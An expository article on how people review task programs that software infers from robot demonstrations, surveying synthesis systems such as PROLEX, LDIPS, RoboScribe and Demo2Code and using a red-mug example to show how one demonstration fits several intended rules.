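# Human review of task programs inferred from demonstrations, before a robot acts

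## What it means to review a robot's inferred program

Some robots learn a task from a person's demonstration, which is a recorded example of the task done by hand, by remote control or in simulation. Software infers the task from the recording. In some systems, it writes the task as a program, which is a readable description, with steps, conditions and loops, that a robot can execute. The person reads this task program, corrects anything that differs from what they meant, and only then lets the robot move.

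*Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that implements this whole cycle for teaching soccer tactics. The user puts on a mixed-reality headset, acts out a tactic among virtual players and explains it aloud. In the running example, the user lures a defender to one side and receives the ball, then passes if the defender chases the user and shoots if the defender goes after the teammate instead. A large vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images as well as text) turns the recording into a program that moves from one action to the next when a condition on the players' positions is met. The user never has to look at code, because the system draws the program as a flow diagram and has a virtual player act it out and narrate. The user corrects the program by speaking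 and marking up the scene. The learner is a simulated player, not a robot, but the same steps apply to a robot.

The cycle can be shorter with robots. The system in *iRoPro* (2021) needs only one demonstration of each action. It compares the state of the world before and after, infers when the action applies and what it changes, and shows both on a screen where the user can edit them. A planner then combines the actions into a sequence. In the closely related *End-User Programming of Low- and High-Level Actions for Robotic Task Planning* (2021), the interface displays the finished plan so the user can check it before the robot carries it out.

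The main alternative to a task program is a neural network trained directly on demonstrations, which a reviewer cannot read. Both are policies, meaning that they map a robot's observations to its actions. The current form of such a network is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) puts most recent VLAs at 3 to 7 billion parameters, and no line in such a network corresponds to "mug" or "red". *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) claims that the network's competence "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". "Edited" slightly overstates this, since engineers can retrain the network on more examples, but nobody can open it, find a mistaken condition and delete it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)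 studied how two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, process the words of an instruction by recording their internal activations while they produced actions. Someone teaching a robot in a kitchen doesn't have the tools to do this. They can watch rollouts, which are single runs of the policy from some starting state, and guess at the rule behind them.

### One demonstration, three programs

Suppose a table holds two red mugs and a blue plate. A person moves both mugs to a shelf and leaves the plate where it is. Here is one program that fits:

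```
for each object x on the table:
    if is_mug(x) and is_red(x):
        grasp(x)
        place(x, shelf)
```

`is_mug` and `is_red` are predicates, which are named true-or-false tests on the world. `grasp` and `place` are skills, which are named low-level routines that move the robot. Together with the loop and the "if", they make up a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with only the operations that one kind of task needs. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from examples, demonstrations or a specification. Here it mostly involves choosing the condition after the "if".

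That choice is open. Without `is_red`, the program moves every mug. Without `is_mug`, it moves every red object. All three versions reproduce the demonstration exactly, because on that table every mug was red and everything red was a mug. They part ways in a new scene with a blue mug and a red candle on the table:

| Program | Blue mug | Red candle |
|---|---|---|
| Move every mug | goes to the shelf | stays |
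| Move every red object | stays | goes to the shelf |
| Move every red mug | stays | stays |

If the person meant "put the mugs away" and the software inferred "move every red object", the robot will shelve a red candle and leave out a mug of another color. This is misinferred intent, a mismatch between the task the person meant to teach and the task the program encodes. No component has malfunctioned, and the program fits all the evidence the software had. A reader who sees `is_red` where they expected `is_mug` can fix the program by changing one word.

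*Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with the same structure. A hotel worker shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. In one guest room the worker takes the dirty sheet from the bed and leaves the clean one, and in the next room takes two dirty ones, putting each sheet in that room's laundry bin. The resulting program has three nested loops, over rooms, beds and sheets, and picks up a sheet if it is dirty and lies on a bed. The recorded actions list only rooms, sheets and bins, so the synthesiser had to take "dirty" and "bed" from its description of the rooms. It could also have tried a condition on the sheets' colour, but it tries "dirty" first because a language model rates cleanliness as more closely related to laundry bins than colour is. That is a sensible guess about what people usually want, but a worker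 who was sorting by colour would have to notice the error when reading the program.

### Origins in programming by demonstration

The difficulty is about as old as the technique. Smith's *Pygmalion* describes a system, completed in 1975, that introduced programming by demonstration, in which the user shows the computer an algorithm on concrete data instead of describing it in a programming language. Halbert then took the idea to office workers. His *Programming by Example* (1984) defined it as programming a software system "in its own user interface". His prototype, SmallStar, simulated the Xerox Star office computer. It recorded what the user did and displayed it as an English-like transcript, which users could read and edit but could not write from scratch. Halbert's *SmallStar* illustrates the mug problem with file names. A user looks at A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and deletes the first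 and the last. The intended rule could be `*.BAS`, `A*.BAS` or `A*.*`, and more examples of the same sort would not settle which. Halbert concluded that software should not try to infer the rule. SmallStar always assumed that the user had picked an object by its name, and users had to open a form to change that description. In trials, users found these descriptions easy to understand.

Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, trace the method to factories at the beginning of the 1980s, where an operator steered a robot through a task while the system stored positions and forces. Software split the recording into subgoals and turned it into readable if-then rules over symbols such as "in contact" and "close-to". Some of these early systems asked the teacher when a demonstration was ambiguous. The symbolic approach lost momentum in the late 1980s as researchers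 increasingly turned to neural networks and statistical models of movement, although Friedrich, Münch and colleagues (1996), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration (RPD)*, still used human interaction to support the inference. According to Billard and colleagues, symbols let a robot learn hierarchies, rules and loops, but somebody has to define the basic controllers in advance. Learning at the level of trajectories handles very different kinds of movement but cannot reproduce complicated high-level tasks. Later systems kept the symbols and worked on the interface. For example, Mollard, Munzer and colleagues, in *Robot Programming from Demonstration, Feedback and Transfer*, extract a high-level plan from demonstrations of an assembly task and let the user correct both the plan and the underlying geometry on screen.

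### Validation and verification

A person who reads the mug program and asks "is this what I want?" is validating it. Validation means judging whether a program or specification matches what the person wants, while verification means checking, often automatically, that a program satisfies a stated specification. A program can pass either check and fail the other.

An automatic checker given the specification "when the robot stops, every red mug that was on the table is on the shelf" would pass all three candidate programs, including the one that also shelves the candle. If the specification also required that "nothing else has moved", only "move every red mug" would pass. But if the person wanted all the mugs put away, the checker would have approved a wrong program and rejected the right one, despite working correctly. The error would be in the specification, and only the person could find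 it.

Robotics papers do not always distinguish verification from validation. *Program Synthesis by Examples for Object Repositioning Tasks* (Feniello, Dang and Birchfield, 2014) describes programs that a user teaches on a tablet for sorting and packing objects, and states that a program can be "rapidly verified and refined in the simulator" before a real robot runs it. If the user checks the program by watching the simulated robot and deciding whether it did the right thing, that is validation. The difference affects how much a "verified" program can be trusted, because a formal proof covers every scene the specification allows for, while a person watching a simulation has seen only a few.

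### Four conditions for a useful review

For a review to stop a mistake, the program has to show the error, the reader has to notice it, the correction has to take effect, and the robot has to behave as the corrected program specifies. Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

P(mistake averted) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(corrected, if noticed) × P(robot complies, if corrected)

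If each factor were 0.9, an invented figure, the product would be about 0.66, so about a third of the mistakes would get through even though each step looks dependable.

A reviewer can see an error by reading the program only if the error is in the text. The error in "Move every red object" is visible. But if the condition were `is_target(x)`, and a trained image classifier computed it, the text would look right whichever objects the classifier picked out. The early factory systems already had a mild form of this problem. Their rules used "close-to", but the distance that counted as close was supplied separately, so a reviewer could not tell from the rule whether the threshold was a good one.

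Whether a reviewer notices a fault in a program depends on human performance, which researchers have often taken for granted. For *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic (a formal notation for what must hold and when) as interpretable by people. They found none that had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. They tested it by asking people whether a given specification would always keep a simulated team safe and let it win a game. That is a harder question than whether a formula makes sense. All three versions of the mug program make sense, but the reader has to imagine a candle that is not on the table to see what is wrong with one of them.

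A correction can also fail to fix the program. Feniello and colleagues let the user refine a program by giving further demonstrations. In the mug case, another demonstration with red mugs and a blue plate would not help the software choose among the three candidates, since all three predict the same movements. The person needs to demonstrate with a blue mug or a red candle. Editing the program directly avoids this problem but creates others. In SmallStar, all uses of one object in a program shared one description, so changing it in one place changed it everywhere. Halbert reports that this was nearly always what users intended. But a user who had recorded two print jobs on one printer, and later wanted the second job on another, had to split the description first. SmallStar also did not check whether an edited program could still run.

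According to *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021), most such systems let users edit the program both before and after execution, and some allow editing while the robot is moving. A correction made after the run improves the next run, but it comes too late to stop the robot from putting the candle on the shelf.

Finally, the robot has to carry out the corrected program. Even if the program is right, the camera may mistake an orange mug for a red one, or the gripper may drop the mug on the way. Or the robot may be controlled by something other than the text the person corrected. Faithfulness is the degree to which the program or plan a person reads describes the process that produces the robot's behaviour, and it depends first of all on how the two are connected.

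### Three relations between program and robot

In the simplest arrangement, the robot's software runs the program directly. In the hotel program, it executes the loop, evaluates the test for dirty sheets and calls the routine that grabs one. Editing the condition changes which sheets the robot picks up, as long as the underlying predicates and skills work correctly. The program doesn't have to come from a demonstration. Jena and colleagues describe a family of systems, starting with Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes Python from a spoken or typed instruction, and the robot runs the code by calling a fixed set of perception and control routines.

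In other systems, the program summarises a neural policy. Researchers produce such summaries by distillation, which means training a simple policy, such as a small program, to imitate a neural one. For example, a network that has learned to tidy tables might be distilled into the program "move every red mug", which matches the network's choices in nearly every rollout. An owner who wants the blue mugs put away as well would be right to delete `is_red`. But if the network still controls the arm, the robot will leave the blue mugs on the table, because the edit changes only the summary. Engineers can avoid this by running the distilled program in place of the network, but then the owner has to accept whatever the program does worse than the network.

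A third possibility is that a model writes the plan while it acts. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its model Gemini Robotics 1.5 as one that "thinks before taking action and shows its process", and Kadam and Parsa describe several others. π0.5 predicts a subtask in words before it predicts movements. In Hi Robot, one model writes subtasks and a separate controller carries them out. Kadam and Parsa describe such two-level designs as a product of two policies, which in words comes to:

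P(step and movements) = P(step, given the instruction and all images so far) × P(movements, given the step, the current images and the joint readings)

The first factor is the high-level policy, which produces an intermediate step that may be a phrase such as "pick up the red mug". The second is the low-level policy, which chooses the next stretch of movements from that phrase, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. A person can read the phrase, but because the low-level policy also uses the images, the phrase affects the arm's movements only to the extent that the network has learned to follow it. A network trained mostly on examples of people picking up the nearest object might reach for the nearest mug regardless of which mug the phrase names.

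This arrangement also changes when a person can review the robot's program. The mug program is complete before the robot moves, so its owner can spend ten minutes reviewing it. A model that writes one subtask at a time, based on what the cameras currently show, gives the owner no complete program to approve in advance. Hi Robot accepts spoken corrections during the task, which helps someone who is present and can react before the gripper acts.

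## How a program is inferred from demonstrations

Inferring a task program is a search problem. The DSL determines which programs the software can write, and the demonstrations rule out most of them. But there are far too many possible programs to try one by one, and several usually fit the demonstrations equally well. Synthesis systems differ mainly in how they narrow the search and how they choose among the programs that fit.

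### The simplest program that fits

Feniello and colleagues built a system for sorting and packing objects on a tabletop. An overhead camera finds each object and measures its position, angle, size, aspect ratio and dominant colour. The teacher then drags pictures of the objects around on a tablet, so a demonstration consists of the arrangements before and after the change.

The DSL is stack-based, which means that each command takes its inputs from the top of a shared pile of values and puts its result back there. This program moves every red object to one spot:

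```
things ['color @ 'red =] filter 13 27 1.57 moveall
```

`things` puts the list of all objects on the stack. The test in brackets fetches an object's colour and compares it with red, and `filter` keeps the objects that pass. The three numbers are a position and an angle, and `moveall` sends the objects there. The language has about 50 operators, but only 14 can appear in a finished program.

Fifty operators allow about 10^17 programs of ten steps, too many for the synthesiser to try them all. It starts from the objects that the teacher moved and looks for a test that separates them from the rest. It generates a test for each colour and for ranges of each measurement, along with the negation of every test. If no single test selects exactly the right objects, the synthesiser combines tests. When a test selects all the right objects and a few wrong ones, it adds an "and not" condition to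 exclude the wrong ones. When two tests each select part of the right set, it joins them with "or". It then pairs the resulting tests with possible movements, such as sending everything to one place or spreading the objects over several. The system evaluates the resulting hundreds of thousands of candidates on the teacher's examples in several seconds.

Often several candidates score about equally well, and the system then ranks the simplest first. It measures complexity by counting the nodes in the program's syntax tree (a diagram of how the parts nest), with extra weight for complicated operators. In the mug example, "move every red object" needs one test and "move every red mug" needs two, so the system would rank the shorter program first until a demonstration ruled it out. The camera software also has no category for mugs, so the synthesiser would have to describe them by a range of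 widths or aspect ratios.

In one task the teacher wanted to move only solid black pens. The first scene held two black pens and some coloured markers, and the synthesiser produced "move all black things". After a second demonstration, in a scene with black erasers and a black marker, it produced a program that moves black things whose aspect ratio is not between 0.11 and 0.52. Feniello and colleagues count this as the correct program, and their system translates it into English, but a reader needs to know the aspect ratio of a pen to confirm it.

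The paper shows programs for six tasks, each learned from one or two demonstrations, but reports no success rates. The method outputs the program that conforms "as best as possible" to the demonstrations, so the program isn't guaranteed to match them exactly.

### PROLEX: loops and conditions from a list of actions

Household tasks need more structure than a filter and a destination. Patton and colleagues' tool, PROLEX, produced the hotel program, which has three nested loops. PROLEX takes a list of named actions, each with the objects involved, and a symbolic description of the rooms that gives every object's type, properties and relations to other objects. It outputs a program that produces exactly the same list of actions when run from the same starting state.

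PROLEX begins by throwing detail away. It replaces each object with its type, so that "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" become the same symbol. The hotel worker's 12 actions turn into this string:

```
go open grab put close   go open grab put grab put close
```

An off-the-shelf tool then looks for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. A star means "repeat any number of times" and a question mark means "optional". Here are two patterns that match the hotel string:

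```
(go open (grab put)* close)*
(go open (((grab put)?)*)* close)*
```

The two are equivalent as patterns, and the second looks needlessly complicated. But they become different programs, because PROLEX translates a star into a loop and a question mark into an "if". The first pattern becomes a loop over rooms with an inner loop that grabs every object it reaches. The second has another inner loop and a condition on what to grab. PROLEX tries simpler patterns first because they are more likely to work in new rooms.

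The result is a sketch, a program with its control flow in place and holes where the details should go:

```
for each ??:
    go there and open the bin
    for each ??:
        for each ??:
            if ??:
                grab the sheet and put it in the bin
    close the bin
```

PROLEX also adds steps in which the robot searches for objects. The recording contains no such steps, but the robot needs them because it has to find a bin before it can open it.

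Filling the holes takes the most computation, because each could take any of dozens of object types or a great many properties and relations. PROLEX keeps a queue of partly filled programs. It takes the most promising one, fills one hole in every permitted way and adds the resulting programs to the queue.

PROLEX ranks candidates by how promising they are using BERT, a language model that is small by current standards and was trained to guess blanked-out words. PROLEX turns the partial program into rough English with a blank for the hole. In the worked example, the probabilities for the sheet's property are 0.75 for "dirty", 0.2 for "folded" and 0.02 for "white". PROLEX runs each finished candidate on the recorded starting state before accepting it, so it rejects any program that contradicts the demonstration, however highly BERT ranks it. But PROLEX stops at the first candidate that passes,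 so when several programs fit, BERT's ranking largely determines which one the user gets.

PROLEX also discards partial programs that no completion could make reproduce the demonstrations. It computes a regular expression that covers every action list a completion could produce, and checks whether the demonstration matches it. For example, each hotel room has two sheets, so without its "if", the hotel sketch loops over the sheets and grabs both. No way of filling the remaining holes will produce the single grab that the worker made in the first room, so PROLEX can drop that partial program and all its completions. Patton and colleagues prove that this pruning never removes a program that reproduces the demonstrations. If such a program exists within the bounds of the search, PROLEX will find it given enough time.

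The evaluation of PROLEX used 40 household tasks. Of these, 25 came from the Behavior project, a collection of activities for simulated household robots, and 15 came from a survey of students. Each task ran in three simulated homes with 140, 295 and 1,109 objects, for 120 benchmarks in total. With one demonstration and a limit of 120 seconds, PROLEX returned a program in 80% of cases, and in 36% it needed no more than five seconds.

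PROLEX returned about 96 programs, and 81% of them were equivalent to the correct one. The other 18 or so were wrong, although they too reproduced their demonstrations perfectly. The test conditions were also favorable. The researchers produced each demonstration by writing the correct program and running it, so the demonstrations had none of the forgotten sheets or detours that a person might introduce.

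The wrong programs had two main causes, both in the demonstrations. If the home held only one object of some type, PROLEX might not write a loop over that type. If the demonstrator acted on every object of a type, or on none, PROLEX could not infer a condition. Such mistakes were rarer in the more cluttered homes, where fewer programs happen to act on exactly the same objects. Most timeouts occurred because BERT had predicted the wrong type of object to look for, and the search ran out of time exploring that type's properties.

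Patton and colleagues also switched off parts of PROLEX to see what each contributed. It solved none of the benchmarks without the sketches, 19 percentage points fewer without pruning, and 8 points fewer without BERT, so it relies mostly on conventional pattern matching.

The comparisons with other tools are less informative. CVC5, a general-purpose synthesis solver, worked only from the start and end states because its input format cannot express the steps between. It solved only 25% of the tasks in the simplest home even when the researchers supplied the correct sketch, while PROLEX solved 88% without that help. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks when its prompt included the full description of the home. In small test environments, its success rate fell to zero when the researchers added ten irrelevant objects. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

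### LDIPS: physical units as a filter

Some robots have to choose between skills several times a second, and a list of steps is no use for that. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*, infer rules for this kind of choice in robot soccer and simulated driving. Their method, LDIPS, takes as input a set of recorded moments, each with the robot's current skill, the positions and velocities of robot and ball, and the skill that came next. In one example it produces these rules, given here in plainer notation:

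```
if current skill is Kick
   or (distance to ball < 150 and speed relative to ball < 100): Kick
else if speed of ball > 100: Intercept
else: GoTo
```

A user had written the outline of this program. LDIPS filled in the numbers and found that the second rule should depend on the ball's speed. Without an outline, LDIPS generates one with a separate condition for each change of skill.

The search has three layers. The outermost takes one change of skill at a time, such as from GoTo to Kick. It collects the moments when the robot made that change as positive examples, and the moments when the robot was in GoTo and did something else as negative ones. It then proposes a form for the condition, such as two comparisons joined by "and". The middle layer tries quantities to compare, such as the distance between robot and ball. The innermost layer uses a constraint solver to look for thresholds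 that make the condition true for every positive example and false for every negative one. If there are no such thresholds, LDIPS tries other quantities. If no candidate up to a set size works, it reports that it found no consistent program.

The number of possible quantities grows quickly, so LDIPS uses physical dimensions to limit it. It records the units of every quantity as exponents of length, time and mass, so a distance is [1, 0, 0] and a speed is [1, −1, 0]. It adds or compares two quantities only if these exponents match, which rules out expressions such as "distance plus speed". If two expressions give the same result on every demonstration, LDIPS also discards one of them.

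For the soccer attacker, the two filters together cut the candidates from 14,184 to 175. With neither filter, Holtz and colleagues could not synthesise a program. With only the filter on values, their program scored on 78% of attempts instead of 87%, presumably because some physically meaningless formulas fit the examples by chance.

The filter on values makes choices that the reviewer can't see in the finished program. If a quantity x was never negative in the demonstrations, then x and |x| had the same values, and LDIPS discards one of them. On the field they may be different rules, because |x| ignores which side the ball is on.

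In simulation, the synthesised attacker reached 87%, compared with 89% for the hand-written program that supplied the demonstrations. A neural network reached 78% after training on about a thousand times as many examples, but only 25% with the 750 examples that LDIPS used. On a real robot, the synthesised attacker fell to 50%, then recovered to 64% after the researchers adjusted only its thresholds, using ten runs on the real robot. Because the program's structure did not change, someone who had already reviewed it would need to check only the new thresholds.

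### RoboScribe: learning the vocabulary too

In all these systems an engineer supplies the vocabulary, such as `grab`, `dirty` or `Kick`. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, try to work without an engineer-supplied vocabulary. Their system, RoboScribe, gets 50 demonstrations of a task, recorded as the positions of the gripper and objects at each moment, with no markers between steps. It also needs an environment to practise in and a test for whether the goal has been reached. From these it derives predicates, skills and the program that connects them.

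For a task such as lifting a block to a target point, it works like this:

1. RoboScribe trains a single neural controller to do the whole task by trial and error, with a reward only for complete success. This usually fails, because the controller never happens to grasp the block.
2. It compares the states just before success in the demonstrations with the states in the failed runs. A decision tree finds a measurable difference between them, in this case that the distance between gripper and block is below some threshold.
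3. That difference becomes a predicate and a subgoal. RoboScribe splits the task there and trains a controller for each part, with a reward that grows as the robot gets closer to the subgoal.
4. If the program still fails too often, RoboScribe repeats the comparison and splits the task again.

Loops come from repetition among the predicates. If the next missing subgoal is one that RoboScribe has already learned, such as "a block is at its target", it puts the corresponding steps in a loop. It then works out the order from the demonstrations by asking which condition was true of each block while the demonstrator was handling it and false at other times. For stacking a tower, the result amounts to this:

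```
while some block b is not at its target
      and no block with a lower target is still out of place:
    run controller 1 on b until distance(gripper, b) < c1
    run controller 2 on b until distance(b, target of b) < c2
```

Cui and colleagues call the first stopping condition `hold`, but its formula only measures distance, and a gripper can be near a block without holding it.

In simulated tasks, RoboScribe needed between two and six rounds of splitting on average. For lifting a single block, ten demonstrations were enough for a success rate of 99.8%. After training on towers of four blocks, the tower program succeeded in 55% of runs with five blocks and 15% with six, though a specialised neural method succeeded in less than 5% when it moved to taller towers. The program's loop is correct for any number of blocks, so the failures probably come from the neural controllers it calls.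 A reviewer could therefore be right to approve the program, and the robot could still fail to build the tower.

An explicit program did help when the task changed. In one variant of a pushing task, the robot had to push the blocks in a particular order to keep them out of each other's way. RoboScribe used new demonstrations to rewrite only the loop condition, without retraining any controller. It succeeded in 86.3% of runs, compared with 81.3% for a neural policy trained further on the variant.

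The learned predicates are sometimes hard to read. In one of five training runs on the pushing task, RoboScribe produced a condition requiring that the block be near its target, the gripper be near the block, and the two line up with the target. It needed all three requirements because an imperfect controller had pushed some blocks almost to the target and then moved away. The formula therefore partly reflects the controller's mistakes, which a reader could not guess from the text. The language is also limited to positions, distances and angles, so it cannot express "dirty".

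RoboScribe always stops after a finite number of rounds and returns either a program or a report of failure. A program counts as a success if it reaches the goal in a high enough share of test runs, even if it gets there differently from the demonstrator.

### Code written by a language model

*Demo2Code* (Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2023) infers a program without searching a space of programs. Its input is an instruction, such as "make a burger", and demonstrations written as lists of the facts that changed at each moment ("patty6 is cooked"). GPT-3.5 turns this input into a program in two stages.

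The model first summarises each demonstration separately. It turns changes of state into actions, and actions into subtasks such as cooking or stacking, until it rates the summary as short enough. Then it merges the summaries into a single specification in English, with lines like "Cook that patty at that stove". In the second stage, it writes a main program from the specification. This program may call functions that do not exist yet, so the model then writes each missing function, and any missing functions that those call, until every function is either written or already in the robot's library. Working in small steps matters most for long tasks, where asking the model to write code directly from the demonstrations worked badly.

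The demonstrations provided information that the instructions lacked. On tabletop tasks, code generated from instructions alone passed the tests for the intended result 19% of the time, while code from Demo2Code, which also uses demonstrations, passed 88% of the time. In a simulated kitchen, the figures were 29% and 59%. For seven real videos of people washing dishes, Demo2Code matched the person's habits in five cases, such as whether they soaped everything before rinsing or finished each dish in turn. Code from instructions alone matched them in two.

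Reviewers can't assume that a program is correct because it runs without an error. In the kitchen results, 79% of Demo2Code's runs finished without an error but only 59% passed the tests, so about one run in five ended normally with the wrong result. The program for a lettuce and tomato burger ran every time but never passed. The method doesn't check that the code reproduces the demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues describe automatic verification as an open challenge.

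This looseness also helps when facts are missing from the recording. Demo2Code's pass rate in the kitchen stayed about the same when a tenth of the recorded facts were deleted at random. PROLEX has to match its input exactly, so if an action were missing from the recording, it would return a program that reproduces the omission or no program at all. Extra facts had a larger effect on Demo2Code, reducing its successes on the dishwashing videos from five to two.

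Newer systems let the model run and revise its code. *Encore* (2026) criticizes Demo2Code for using summaries that fix in advance what information the model receives, and for writing the code in a single pass. Encore instead gives condensed but uninterpreted measurements to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs. It then freezes the program and tests it on starting states it had held back. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) is another successor, which addresses moving from one domain to another.

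*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single visual recording of a person and a short description of the task. A coding agent divides the recording into phases and writes a subgoal and a success test for each. The system rebuilds the scene in simulation and generates variations on it. The agent then writes a program for each phase, runs it in all the variations and revises it when a test fails. Liu and colleagues applied this method to eight tasks that involve pushing, sliding or flipping objects, both in simulation and on a real arm. In one task, the robot has to flip a cereal box before it can grasp it.

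A program for flipping an object specifies the roles (the object, the surface, something to flip it against, and the tool) and the angle of the flip. Its success test checks that the object has turned by that angle and come to rest where it should. An optimiser works out the movement when the robot acts. In a new scene, the system only has to decide which object plays which role, and the program stays the same.

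In this loop, the agent infers both the program and its success tests from the same recording. One misreading could make both wrong, so a person still has to validate the result. Since a success test can be much shorter than the code it checks, a reviewer with little time might do better to start with the tests.

Other recent systems take different input. *Representation-Guided Generation and Integration of Executable Programs for Robot Manipulation* (Yang, Yu and Fan, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes perception and planning code from pictures of a start and a goal. The model wrote the code once for each kind of task, and the system then reused it unchanged. A real robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials. A picture of the goal doesn't show how the person reached it, so it couldn't convey a preference for soaping all the dishes first. The paper also describes PDDLLM, which uses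 one demonstration and simulated trials to derive a planning domain, a list of actions with their conditions and effects. iRoPro shows its users something similar on screen.

### What the reviewer receives

These methods leave the reviewer with very different things to read:

| System | Length | Vocabulary | Relation to the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feniello and colleagues | One to four lines | Colours, measurements, coordinates | Closest match found |
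| PROLEX | About a dozen lines for the hotel task | Everyday words that an engineer defined | Reproduces every action exactly |
| LDIPS | A condition for each change of skill | Named skills, physical quantities, thresholds | Agrees with every recorded choice, or there is no program |
| RoboScribe | A few lines and a loop | Distances, angles, neural controllers | Reaches the same goal in most test runs |
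| Demo2Code | A main program and many helper functions | Function names that the model chose | No guarantee |
| RAPID | Several phases, each with roles and a test | Roles, relations and effects on objects | Passes tests that the agent wrote |

A short program is not necessarily easy to review. RoboScribe's tower program is short because most of the behaviour is inside two neural controllers. Demo2Code's output is much longer, but a reader can tell from a name like `cook_until_is_cooked` what the function is for, though they have to open it to check that it does that. The English specification is easier still to review, but the robot runs the code, and the model may not have followed the specification when writing it.

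The guarantees in the last column change what a reviewer needs to look for. With PROLEX or LDIPS, the program is certain to fit the recording, so the reviewer can concentrate on situations that the demonstrations left out. With Demo2Code, the program may be wrong even about what the person showed. Where a simulator is available, running the code from the recorded starting state and comparing the outcome would easily catch many of these errors. However, a program that reproduces every action will also reproduce any mistake the person made during the demonstration, and the reviewer will have to recognise it as a mistake.

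Some recent work uses "program" for something that nobody can read this way. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) compiles a demonstration into an "effect program", which consists of the paths that points on the moved objects take through space, the places where the person held those objects, and their final arrangement. Using programs compiled from single videos of people, a robot arm completed 36 of 40 trials. If the paths were drawn over a picture of the scene, a person could see where each object would go, but not why the robot would move one object and leave another.

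## Why one demonstration fits several intentions

The person who shelved two red mugs had one task in mind, but the recording fits three programs. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, give a definition that covers this situation. Take every program the DSL can express, run each one from the recorded starting state, and keep those that produce the recorded result:

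consistent set = { p in the DSL : p(s) = r for every recorded start s and result r }

Each further demonstration adds another starting scene and result that a program must match, so it can shrink the set of programs that fit but never enlarge it. An answer to a question such as "What should happen in this scene?" has the same effect.

Many candidate programs can remain even after a second example. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected programs that fit two examples of a task, about 50 per task for reshaping tables and about 1,100 for editing photos. Some of these were different ways of writing the same thing, but in photo editing 87% of the pairs of programs differed in what they did.

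When a synthesiser outputs only one of the programs that fit a demonstration, the reviewer doesn't see the others. PROLEX stops searching at the first program that fits. A reviewer who reads "move every red object" can't tell that "move every mug" fitted equally well. If the screen showed both, the reviewer could easily see the difference.

### The mug example in numbers

Suppose the DSL has two predicates, `is_mug` and `is_red`, which a program can join with "and". The DSL can express four programs: move every object, every mug, every red object, or every red mug. The plate stayed on the table, which rules out "move every object", but the other three programs all fit the demonstration.

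To compare the three programs, the software needs to weight them. One simple way to favour short programs is to start each with a weight of 1 and halve it for every test the program contains. "Mug" and "red" have one test each, so they each get 1/2, and "red mug" has two, so it gets 1/4. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.25 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The demonstration doesn't change these probabilities.

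Any program the synthesiser outputs has at least a 60% chance of being wrong under the synthesiser's own weights. The synthesiser also has to break a tie between "mug" and "red", perhaps by taking whichever predicate an engineer happened to list first.

Questions about objects that weren't on the table settle the matter:

| What the person has answered | Mug | Red | Red mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
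| The blue mug should move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The blue mug should stay | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The blue mug should stay, the red candle should move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The blue mug should stay, the red candle should stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first answer is enough with probability 0.4. Otherwise the person has to answer both questions, so the average is 1.6 questions. The person doesn't have to read a program or give another demonstration.

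### Where the mismatch comes from

The mug case is ambiguous because there are too few examples. The intended program is in the set, and one well-chosen scene would single it out. Program synthesis generally assumes that people can supply sufficient examples. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing. It could fail here because someone who is thinking "mugs" has no particular reason to put a red candle on the table.

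The synthesiser can also return the wrong program because the DSL cannot express the intent. If the language has `is_red` but no `is_mug`, a person who demonstrates with a red mug and means "move every mug" will get "move every red object", which fits the demonstration. If that person then demonstrates with a blue mug, the synthesiser either finds no program or builds a substitute for `is_mug` from properties it can measure, as Feniello and colleagues' system did when it described pens by their aspect ratio. More examples might improve the substitute, but an engineer has to add the missing predicate to fix the problem.

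The demonstrator can also cause the error. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that people may neglect some aspects of a task because they have too much to think about or because the movement is physically difficult. A synthesiser that must fit the demonstration exactly will then search for a rule that explains the lapse.

Even a flawless demonstration can leave out the reason for an action. Suppose the person leaves one mug on the table because a guest is still drinking from it. The recording shows only that the mug stayed, and the software might attribute this to the mug's colour or its distance from the edge. The person can explain the reason aloud, which is one argument for narrated demonstrations like those in Kim and colleagues' soccer system.

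Merker and colleagues detect some neglected aspects automatically. Instead of a program, their robot learns a reward function, which scores how good a behaviour is. They reason that aspects a person consistently cares about will vary little between demonstrations, while neglected aspects will vary widely. The robot names the widely varying aspects in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, it recovered the intended reward significantly better than with random requests. But low variation can also come from the scene. Every object that moved in the mug demonstration was a red mug, so variation alone would not show whether colour or object type mattered.

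### Missing conditions

A missing condition may be harder to notice than a wrong one. Someone who wants only the red mugs moved can see that "blue" is wrong in `is_mug(x) and is_blue(x)`. But if the program contains only `is_mug(x)`, nothing in it contradicts what they want, so they have to remember that the mugs should be red and then notice that the program doesn't check for it. This is an argument about how people read, and I know of no experiment that settles it for robot programs.

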